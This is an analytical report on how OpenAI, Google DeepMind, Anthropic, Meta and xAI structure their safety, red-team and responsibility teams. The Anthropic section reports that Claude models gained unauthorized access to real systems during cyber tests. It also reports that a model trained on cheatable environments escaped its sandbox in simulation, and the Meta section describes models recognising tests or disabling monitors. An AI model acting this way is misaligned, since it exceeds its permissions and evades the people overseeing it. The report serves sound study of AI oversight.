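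Persuasion shows how much could depend on that exchange. In the framework, OpenAI warned that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. Yet the company's slides on the 2024 elections include Safety Systems among the teams but not Preparedness. This may be only because no model had reached that level, or because the slides covered abuse of existing products. But it suggests that other teams mainly handled election interference once people were using a model. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI went further in April 2025 and stopped testing new models for persuasion before release.

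## Google DeepMind's separation of AGI safety from responsibility work

OpenAI set up its three safety teams in about half a year. Google DeepMind's split between AGI safety and responsibility work is older and came largely from a merger. In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind, its London AI lab, with Google Brain, a team in Google Research. DeepMind already had people working on AGI safety. Fortune (2023) reported that responsible AI was among the subjects that stayed with Google Research, under James Manyika. The new unit therefore began with AGI safety in-house, while much of Google's responsibility work was elsewhere in the company.

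### Two lines of descent

DeepMind had an AGI safety team by 2016. Rohin Shah, who leads the present team, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview recorded in December 2025 that safety was one of Demis Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind, and that the company didn't need to spend money on such a team. Shah has some interest in presenting his employer as sincere, but the date supports him, because in 2016 no law or safety framework called for one and DeepMind had no popular chatbot to protect.

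Two groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, later carried on the work. In February 2024 Google DeepMind put existing safety teams into a new AI Safety and Alignment organization under Anca Dragan, a professor at UC Berkeley. According to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024), the organization would expand into AGI safety but also address the more immediate risks of misinformation and bias. Alignment and Scalable Alignment evolved into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which became part of the new organization.

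Other teams at Google also did responsibility work. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) describes a group of designers, engineers and researchers in Google Research who applied responsible AI practices to product design. The Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) reviewed internal projects against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its AI work. RESIN belonged to the compliance office in Google's global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarizes a press report based on four unnamed sources.

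In early 2024 RESIN lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Google transferred 90 percent of the team to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Trust and Safety was also in global affairs, so the transfer did not move these employees any closer to the model builders. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

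Google DeepMind also had its own responsibility group, the Responsible Development and Innovation team (ReDI), which it mentioned in a spring 2024 job advertisement.

### The April 2024 move

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. He said the company had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. He didn't name those teams, but RESIN fits the description.

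Pichai's reason for the first move was to bring the teams closer to where Google builds its models. He expected the changes as a whole to clarify responsibility and accountability and to strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. His reasoning concerned stages of development more than kinds of harm. The teams that moved to Google DeepMind would be close to model training, while those in Trust and Safety would probably be closer to finished products.

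The responsibility teams also moved as part of a larger reorganization. In the same note, Pichai brought the company's model-building teams together in Google DeepMind, to put the most compute-intensive work in one place and make it clear to the rest of Google where to go for models. Had the responsibility teams stayed in Google Research, they would have been further from the models than before. This is fairly good evidence that the organization of Google's products, rather than a theory of risk, determined where these teams worked.

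The two lines of work did not merge into one team. Later that year, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) summarized ASAT's work and described the Ethics and Responsibility teams as collaborators. For example, ASAT had helped with the topics of value alignment, manipulation and persuasion in a study of the ethics of AI assistants.

### Teams and managers

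Dragan's organization included three teams in 2024. ASAT worked on severe future risks. Gemini Safety worked on safety training for the current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment developed ways to align models with people who hold different values and viewpoints. Dragan therefore led both future and present safety work, in separate teams, while the Ethics and Responsibility teams were outside her organization.

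In 2024, ASAT had between 30 and 50 people in two groups. AGI Alignment researched interpretability and oversight. Frontier Safety developed the Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous abilities. It had concentrated on misuse but was also starting to work on misalignment.

The two halves also chose their work differently. In February 2025, Shah said that team members could generally pick their own projects if they convinced him the work would help and found enough collaborators. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often, probably because someone has to run the tests in its published framework, whether or not they make interesting research.

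| Group | 2024 | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAT | Leaders: Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Executive sponsor: Shane Legg | Same leaders and same two halves | Shah leads the team, which now works on current Gemini models too (July) |
| Gemini Safety | Part of Dragan's organization; safety training for current models | – | Includes a Frontier Safety Mitigation team (undated advertisement) |
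| Responsibility teams | ReDI supports the AGI Safety Council (spring); teams arrive from Google Research (April) | – | About 90 people due to move to global affairs (August) |

These statements don't fully describe the chain of command. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, was ASAT's executive sponsor but may not have managed it. ASAT's 2026 recruitment notice names Shah as leader, but it is unclear whether he still reports to Dragan.

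The Frontier Safety Mitigation team is the most informative addition because risk categories seem to have shaped it much more directly than they shaped the April 2024 move. Google DeepMind advertised for someone to defend models against misuse for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These duties closely followed the misuse domains in Google's framework. Members test and red-team models and build protections both in the model and around it. The advertisement must be fairly recent, since Google added harmful manipulation only in the third version of the framework. By then the name "Frontier Safety" had spread to this team, which sits within Gemini Safety.

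### Two review councils

Google DeepMind also has two internal review bodies, which its undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes briefly. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluates the company's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks that powerful AGI systems could pose in the future. Some of these titles may be out of date, because *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026.

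According to the spring 2024 advertisement, Legg's AGI Safety Council covers extreme risk from misalignment, misuse or structural causes, so the councils don't divide risks by type. A fraudster using a chatbot and a terrorist using a future AI system to start a pandemic are both examples of misuse. The first would presumably go to the Responsibility and Safety Council and the second to the AGI Safety Council, because the harm is far greater and the system more advanced.

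The same advertisement was for an AGI Safety Manager who would sit in ReDI, on the responsibility side, but run the AGI Safety Council's operations and write analyses to inform its decisions. A responsibility team would thus prepare the papers for a council led by ASAT's sponsor. The manager was to be the first operational hire supporting the council and would help define how it worked, which suggests that its procedures were not yet settled in 2024. It is unclear whether anyone filled the post. Google DeepMind describes the two councils as reviewing, advising and safeguarding, but does not mention any power to stop a model.

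### Shah's argument about present safety

After ASAT published its 2024 summary, a commenter objected that the team did too little practical work on current models. The commenter thought a core part of its work should be to attack existing models, use what it learned to train better defences, and repeat the process, because real attacks provide too much information for a safety team to ignore. A big developer has the compute for this and can see both a model's internals and the systems around it, which academic labs usually can't. Most people also use models from a handful of companies, so a weakness in one affects many users. The commenter also asked whether another team might already be doing this work.

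Shah replied that Google DeepMind did a lot of this work, mostly in other teams. Gemini Safety, for example, automated much of its red-teaming. Outsiders saw little of it because applying known techniques rarely leads to a paper.

He also disagreed about ASAT's priorities. He argued that most of the work needed to make current products safe has little to do with the problems that AGI safety researchers study, especially misalignment. He guessed that if the team worked only on present safety practice, its research would progress about ten times more slowly. He still wanted the team to do some practical work, because experiments on real models can expose problems nobody had thought of, and because it would eventually have to put its own research into practice. But he didn't want this to be its main work while models were still fairly limited.

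Shah's factor of ten is a guess, and it applies to a team that works only on current models. The commenter had proposed practical work as one of two main activities, so the figure is little help in estimating how much a team would lose by spending, say, half its time on such work. Shah's remark about limited models is more useful, because it implies that the right division of labour would change as models improved.

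Even in 2024 he saw no sharp boundary between ASAT and Gemini Safety. One goal of several ASAT projects was to develop techniques for current models, including activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity.

### Why ASAT moved closer to Gemini

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar described ASAT as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into production. ASAT had previously avoided working on Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks.

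A fairly new part of ASAT, Deep Alignment, looks for projects whose results are likely to apply to future AI systems, then works with Gemini teams to put those results into production. It has studied how the later stages of Gemini's training affect the model's safety and why simple filters on the training data fail to improve that safety. It has also tried training models on artificial documents to give them good traits. Other ASAT researchers worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into the AI agents that employees use.

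Shah's interview with Wiblin helps explain why this required closer cooperation. Google has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, including safety, following instructions, speed and handling many languages. A change that improves safety may damage something else that nobody thought to check, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. A research team that hands over a good idea has therefore left much of the hard work undone. Shah wanted more people who would get obvious improvements into the product, and relatively fewer who would look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

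Shah also gave tests for present harms a firmer place in the release process than tests for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind checks before every launch whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and Shah said the company would not launch a model with bad enough results. A model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next, but he expected its abilities to grow fairly smoothly. He therefore thought the safety community put too much emphasis on testing for dangerous abilities before each release.

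In its 2026 recruitment notice, ASAT acknowledged that its focus on future systems had probably made it late to some valuable work on present ones, so the commenter was at least partly right. It's harder to say whether Shah was wrong in 2024, because nobody knows which research the team would have given up to start that work sooner.

ASAT remains distinct from Gemini Safety. In the same notice, it said it focuses on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind does, and that it expected much of the work on current systems not to carry over to the dangerous ones. This is in slight tension with Shah and Farquhar's view that progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. Both views can be right if Deep Alignment can identify the problems that do carry over, but the team will learn whether it chose the right ones only when more capable models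 exist.

### How Frontier Safety outgrew ASAT

When Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, ASAT did much of the related work itself. By July 2026, teams across Google were involved. ASAT still drove the internal governance of severe risks and assessed risks with partner teams, but it was less central to developing protections.

Some of this spread was probably inevitable. As Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2024, the framework applies to all of Google, which puts its models into many products instead of a single chatbot. A small research team could lead the writing of such a framework, but to protect every product it needed engineers who could change the production systems and security staff who could protect the models from theft.

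The framework also made it easier to assign misuse and misalignment to different teams. Gemini Safety's mitigation team has an explicit list of misuse domains, while ASAT has kept much of the work on misalignment. The division is incomplete because ASAT's interpretability researchers also helped build protections against misuse.

### Responsibility staff leave Google DeepMind

In late August 2026, Google was planning to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's report, the team's duties include testing models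 for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots.

Some members feared losing their independence and much of their access to the work of Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. A few asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence on models and products.

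Google now wanted responsibility staff to be close to one another, rather than to the model builders as in 2024. If Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, where it was in early 2024, the move brings together the two groups that Google had put in different parts of the company. But this may be only a partial reversal, because it's unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google Research.

The staff were predicting the effects of a move that had not yet happened, but their fears were reasonable. Researchers often learn what to test from informal contact with developers, and a division that handles lobbying has an obvious interest in how lawmakers view findings about harmful chatbots. Google's public statement addressed the worry about influence on products more directly than the worry about independence.

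The weapons tests are the hardest part of the move to explain by risk category. Google's framework treats help with such weapons as a severe risk, yet the responsibility team was doing at least some of this testing, while a team in Gemini Safety built protections against the same kind of misuse. After the move, the testers and the people building the protections could be in different divisions of Google. That would matter less if the responsibility team's tests only supplemented those under the Frontier Safety Framework, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether they did.

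ASAT seems to have stayed where it was. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, researchers who had recently left Google DeepMind, both described their work there as AGI safety. They attributed their departures to the speed of AI development and the danger of superintelligence, not to the reorganization.

The separation between AGI safety and the safety of current models has weakened because ASAT now regards some work on Gemini as part of its job. The separation between AGI safety and responsibility staff has probably grown, since Google planned to put them in different parts of the company. Shah's team shifted towards Gemini because its view of the risks had changed. Google moved the responsibility teams twice in about two and a half years, each time saying it wanted them to work near particular colleagues.

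## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Safeguards and alignment teams

Anthropic organizes its safety teams partly by risk and partly by type of work. The Frontier Red Team studies what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous operation. Safeguards writes the usage rules, detects abuse and stops it. Alignment and Interpretability study the models. Societal Impacts and Economic Research study how the models affect users and the economy.

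### How the Frontier Red Team began

Logan Graham became head of the Frontier Red Team in November 2022, according to his CV for a hearing in the US House of Representatives (Graham, 2025). For the two years to July 2022, he had been a special adviser to the British prime minister, working on AI and other science policy. He may have had little or no team at first, since Anthropic wrote in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an undated statement from after July 2023, that a former UK government official, almost certainly Graham, was leading this work and "launching a new research team".

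In the same statement, Anthropic listed six teams that worked on safety and social questions. It listed the red-teaming lead outside all six, as a Member of Technical Staff. AI companies usually give that title to researchers and engineers, so the red-teaming work may have started on the technical side. The earliest clear account of the team's place in the company is a September 2025 article, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). It reported that the team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, while the other safety and security teams were under technical leaders. Clark called this a "very intentional decision".

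Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) connected the team's work to commitments that AI companies had made at the White House five days earlier, which included testing for biological and cybersecurity risks. The commitments may have helped the work grow, but they can't explain why it started, because Anthropic had already spent six months on its biology project and had itself argued for the commitments. The work more likely started because the company worried about national security and had hired someone who knew how governments handle it.

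By December 2025, Graham had 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. The team tests models before release, but much of its visible output is for the public, including an Anthropic blog about what frontier models mean for national security. In 2025 the team entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people, where it often finished in the top quarter. The blog also covered experiments in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and helped staff work with a robot dog. Graham told Goldman he knew of no other team explicitly tasked with finding such risks as fast as possible and telling the world about them.

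### From Trust and Safety to Safeguards

Anthropic renamed its trust and safety team between May 2024 and February 2025. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (20 May 2024) still calls the team Trust and Safety, while its *Platform Security* (last updated 27 February 2025) calls it the Safeguards Team.

The old name probably lasted until late 2024. That December, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool for studying how people use Claude and mentioned "Trust and Safety systems". In Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a researcher who worked on the tool said that staff could refer suspicious findings to "the trust and safety team". This isn't conclusive, because people often keep using an old name. An undated job advertisement, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, even uses both names in a heading, "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

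The team still does traditional enforcement work. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts. It received 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans, or roughly 4 percent of those appealed. Colleen Reding Mearn, who previously worked on policy and enforcement at YouTube, heads Safeguards Enforcement and Operations, according to her profile at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy.

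Safeguards does more than enforcement. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that writes the usage policy, advises the people who fine-tune models, tests models before release and investigates serious abuse. It also runs classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation. When the team writes rules, it considers five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. These have little in common with the weapons and automated research in Anthropic's safety framework. Safeguards deals with both lists, handling self-harm and election misinformation as well as biological weapons. The team is therefore defined by its function, protecting the product, rather than by a risk category.

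In 2025 Anthropic added a Safeguards Research Team, which began with Mrinank Sharma as its leader and nine colleagues. Its research included jailbreak resistance and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. Having one team work on both kinds of monitoring makes Anthropic less likely to build the same monitor twice.

### Alignment, Interpretability and the study of society

Anthropic's account of its Responsible Scaling Policy names two teams that did alignment work in 2024. Alignment Science worked on threat models, tests and protections. Alignment Stress Testing was a "second line of defense" that looked for weaknesses in other teams' work. For example, it commented on the possibility that the tests of Claude 3 Opus had missed some of the model's abilities. Anthropic shared the team's comments with the board and summarized them for the US Department of Commerce.

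In March 2026, Anthropic described on its Alignment Science blog a method for finding categories of question that reliably make a model act out of character. It also described an AI agent that automates some safety training.

Societal Impacts was one of the six teams Anthropic listed in 2023. Its tool Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, groups conversations into broad topics so researchers can see patterns of use while protecting users' privacy. The results help Safeguards decide what protections to build. Economic Research publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. One recent edition sampled conversations hourly to see how people use Claude at different times.

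| Team | Known leaders | Place in the company | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Red Team | Logan Graham | Policy division (2025); Anthropic Institute (2026) | Tests of dangerous abilities; public reports |
| Safeguards | Colleen Mearn (enforcement); Mrinank Sharma (research, 2025) | Technical leadership (2025) | Usage policy; classifiers; account bans |
| Alignment and Interpretability | – | Probably technical leadership (2025) | Research on models' behaviour and internal workings |
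| Societal Impacts and Economic Research | Jack Clark, as head of the Institute | Anthropic Institute (2026) | Studies of how people use Claude and its economic effects |

Anthropic's research page lists no heads for the Alignment or Interpretability teams. The table places both teams based on Goldman's general statement about the company's other safety teams.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic combined the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. Clark took charge as Head of Public Benefit, and Sarah Heck became head of the Public Policy team. The Institute had around 30 people from the three teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. If the red team still had about 15 researchers, it supplied about half of the Institute's staff.

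The Institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic learns from building frontier models and to work with outsiders on the risks. Its three teams are linked more by this shared audience than by a shared risk category. In its May research agenda, Anthropic (2026) named four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. The red team's subjects fall mostly under threats and resilience.

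Before the merger, some outside experts had doubts about the red team's place in the policy division. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in a company shapes its incentives. She thought this placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. Clark replied that the team's evidence was meant to guide both the company's decisions and public debate. He said its main purpose was safety, although he also expected it to lead to a far larger market for AI.

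The Institute partly addresses Weedon's objection, because the red team no longer shares a head with the staff who argue for Anthropic's positions on export controls and energy. Anthropic later gave policy its own, more senior leader by appointing Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as Chief Global Affairs Officer. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

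A testing team whose job is to inform the public would find it harder to bury an alarming result, and it can succeed without a product launch. But it also has a reason to prefer striking demonstrations to repeating the same tests on every new model. In biology, it may be unable to publish its most important results. Anthropic withheld the details of its 2023 findings because they were highly sensitive, so the public had to trust its summary.

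### Who tests a model before release

Anthropic's announcement of the Institute doesn't mention release tests, so the answer has to come from other evidence, most of it older.

In 2024, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing teams built the tests for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. A Responsible Scaling Team coordinated the wider effort. The Frontier Red Team was still closely involved a year later, when Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) drew on its work across four model releases. Anthropic's August 2025 account of the Safeguards team's pre-release work also included tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

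Graham still led the red team after the Institute opened. In Fox Business's *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026), he called red teams like his critical for testing models' protections and argued for testing early.

The red team therefore probably still designs or runs many of the specialized tests, while Safeguards checks the protections and Alignment examines the model's behaviour. If so, the merger changed the team's manager more than its work on releases. Alternatively, the Institute's researchers may now mostly study long-term implications, with other teams running the routine tests. In July 2026, Anthropic said only that the red team "analyzes the implications" of frontier models in its three fields, which would fit either possibility.

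### How a biological finding became a safeguard

Anthropic's work on biological weapons is the best documented example of a finding being passed from one team to another. The work began with the 2023 project, in which researchers and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing a model without its usual monitoring. They first worked out what information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it and how accurate it would have to be. A single alarming answer usually wouldn't be enough, because making a weapon requires many correct pieces of information.

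They found that the model could sometimes give expert-level answers, rarely in most of the areas they studied but frequently in others. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small but growing fast, and might become real within two to three years.

The same project produced the first safeguards. A change in training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and classifiers made it harder to collect a long series of dangerous details. Anthropic had already added both to its public model when it published the findings in July 2023, though it did not name the teams that built them.

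By 2024 the handover was more formal. The Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science determined which abilities would require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Security, Alignment Science, and Trust and Safety then developed those protections, and the red team and Alignment Science advised on how to match them to the threats. Alignment Science's involvement in both stages probably made them easier to coordinate.

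In February 2025 the red team received results from a controlled trial that suggested a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members spent hours studying the results but still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days, according to the news site Hvylya's account of a TIME investigation. In a report that March, Anthropic concluded that its models were still below the thresholds for substantially higher risk.

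Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with its next model, Claude Opus 4. Goldman credited the red team's assessments for the decision, which the company called "precautionary and provisional". The activation came slightly less than two years after the 2023 warning, so the forecast was reasonable, though a precaution doesn't prove that the model could have helped someone build a weapon.

The main new protection was a set of constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges. Graham's CV lists him as a co-author of the paper that introduced them, and its first author was Sharma, who then led the Safeguards Research Team. In this handover, some of the knowledge probably moved with the people rather than through documents.

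After that, Safeguards had to keep the protection working in the product. Members of the team wrote in a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that Safeguards builds the classifiers and probes that run over every Opus conversation. Anthropic's job listing *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* is for someone to connect the research, inference (the staff who run the models), product and safety teams during a launch.

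Even so, from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million conversations that contractors had with Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. The red team had found the danger and Safeguards had built the classifiers, but apparently nobody had made sure that they covered every way of reaching the models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic now defines the goal of Safeguards as preventing dangerous use both through its products and "within Anthropic itself". In a June 2026 version, it also acknowledges that its goals require people to coordinate "across reporting lines".

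The filters could also be too strict, so tuning them required knowledge of users as well as weapons. When users asked Claude Fable 5 about biology, the system sometimes switched to a less capable model, even for ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced these switches by about 85 percent in testing.

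### Changes after the July 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an outside partner's environment, which a configuration error had left open to the internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards so that the tests could measure their full ability.

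Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announces many new procedures but no new safety team, head or reporting line. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also extended monitoring to most of its employees' use of AI agents and asked outside testers to check their environments before every evaluation. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April, so that transfer was not a response to the incidents.

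The incidents spanned misuse and misalignment. The tests were meant to measure how much a model could help an attacker, but they showed that the model itself would take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, recklessness and motivated reasoning. The models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. Anthropic is using interpretability methods to examine their internal states and find out, so a team organized around a method is probably helping to investigate a failure that began in a misuse test.

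Anthropic conceded that its monitoring had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by others. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that the first incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

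Some of the most important alignment work took place outside the research teams. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month while its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the system. The teams flagged more than 10 percent of the training environments for problems. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

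To test the effect of training environments that allow cheating, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The company suspects that flaws left in its normal training contributed to the July incidents. Its alignment training and reinforcement learning teams are now working together to improve the training environments.

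In a later post on the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour. One is a hacking challenge with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, which tests whether the model breaks the rules or gives up. Such a test requires cybersecurity experts to build the challenge and alignment researchers to interpret the result.

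## Safety teams at Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In their written policies, Meta, xAI and Microsoft list much the same severe risks as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If risk categories determine how a company organizes its safety staff, these three should have teams similar to those of the other companies. They publish much less about their staff, so the comparison is uneven.

The lists are similar partly because Meta, xAI and Microsoft all agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Developers also shared ideas with each other. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover risks including weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks.

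### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta had teams working on the harms of its products long before it had a safety framework. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help Facebook's other teams spot problems early. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, when Meta disbanded it in September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would find other roles for most members, but it did not guarantee everyone a job.

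The Responsible AI team was a separate group that Meta formed in 2019. According to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*, it looked for problems in the company's approach to AI, such as training data that was not diverse enough. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) describes the team as mainly responsible for preventing any harm from the AI that Meta developed and used. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that some members had lost their jobs in layoffs earlier in 2023.

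Meta broke up the rest of its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information first reported the breakup, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it. Most members moved to the Generative AI product division, which was nine months old, and others moved to AI infrastructure, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

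Carvill's statement may well be true, but supporting such work is different from having it as your job, and it is unclear how much time the former members spent on it once they had to satisfy product managers. Meta reportedly made the change to put more resources into generative AI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the company had changed its mind about bias or other harms, so its product plans explain the breakup better than its risk categories do.

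### Who tests for severe risks at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta published a post about the update on 8 April 2026, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*. Meta's four conditions for including a risk are nearly the same as OpenAI's five. OpenAI lists measurability separately, while Meta includes it under plausibility by requiring a scenario that testers can simulate.

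The categories still differ in their details. Meta's cybersecurity category includes fraud on a huge scale, such as "pig butchering", in which a scammer slowly wins a victim's trust before taking their money. Meta probably included fraud partly because scammers look for victims on its platforms, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

For loss of control, Meta focuses on two failures that could lead to many different disasters. The company might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, for example because the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. Or it might lose the ability to monitor a model in use, for example because the model disables the monitor.

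Meta describes a single process for all three categories. People from fields such as engineering, security, law and policy assess the risks, with outside experts where needed. The company chooses tests according to what a model can do rather than using a fixed set, so a model that becomes good enough at coding would typically face cybersecurity tests. Red-teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks begins once a model reaches certain levels of performance in related skills.

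In its chapters on governance and thresholds, Meta names two posts but no team that runs the tests for any category. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for carrying out risk assessments and protections and for Meta's published reports on its models. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and compute. A separate governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk.

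One director is therefore responsible for all three categories. It is unclear from Meta's description whether the director has separate biology and cyber teams or borrows experts from elsewhere in Meta each time a model needs testing.

### Safety work in Meta Superintelligence Labs

In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg reorganized all of Meta's AI work around superintelligence (Goldman, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, 2025). That month Meta made Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, its first chief AI officer (The Next Web, 2026). The chief AI officer, who now supervises severe risks, is therefore also in charge of building the models. Wang led Meta Superintelligence Labs in March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer*, 2026).

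In August 2025 Meta planned to divide the new organization into research, product and infrastructure, with four teams, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. Safety was not one of the three areas, but a safety group could belong to any of them, so the plan is weak evidence of how many people worked on safety.

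Meta tried to add safety staff in June 2026 by hiring three founders and other employees of Virtue AI, a security startup. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to strengthen the security of its AI agents. Virtue AI's products included automated red-teaming and guardrails that work while a model is running, both of which can address many kinds of risk.

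Meta split the new hires between two managers rather than putting them in a single safety team. Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's older research lab, FAIR, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, which relays an Axios report. As far as the accounts show, neither manager was the Director of Alignment and Risk, though the founders could still have worked with the director.

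Meta let the group go about four months later. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed this to clashing work styles and said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). Stone's statement suggests that other people there do this work, but it doesn't identify them, and the founders' account is missing.

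### How xAI's list grew from two categories to four

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and it is now a subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX. xAI's first attempt at a safety framework, *RMF Draft* (2025), covered malicious use and loss of control. xAI kept both categories in its August 2025 version and its December 2025 version (xAI, 2025).

By June 2026, xAI listed four risk categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026). The company says it followed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's governance framework, which also responds to that code, has the same four categories. This is strong evidence that regulation can change a company's list of risks, but it isn't evidence that xAI changed its teams.

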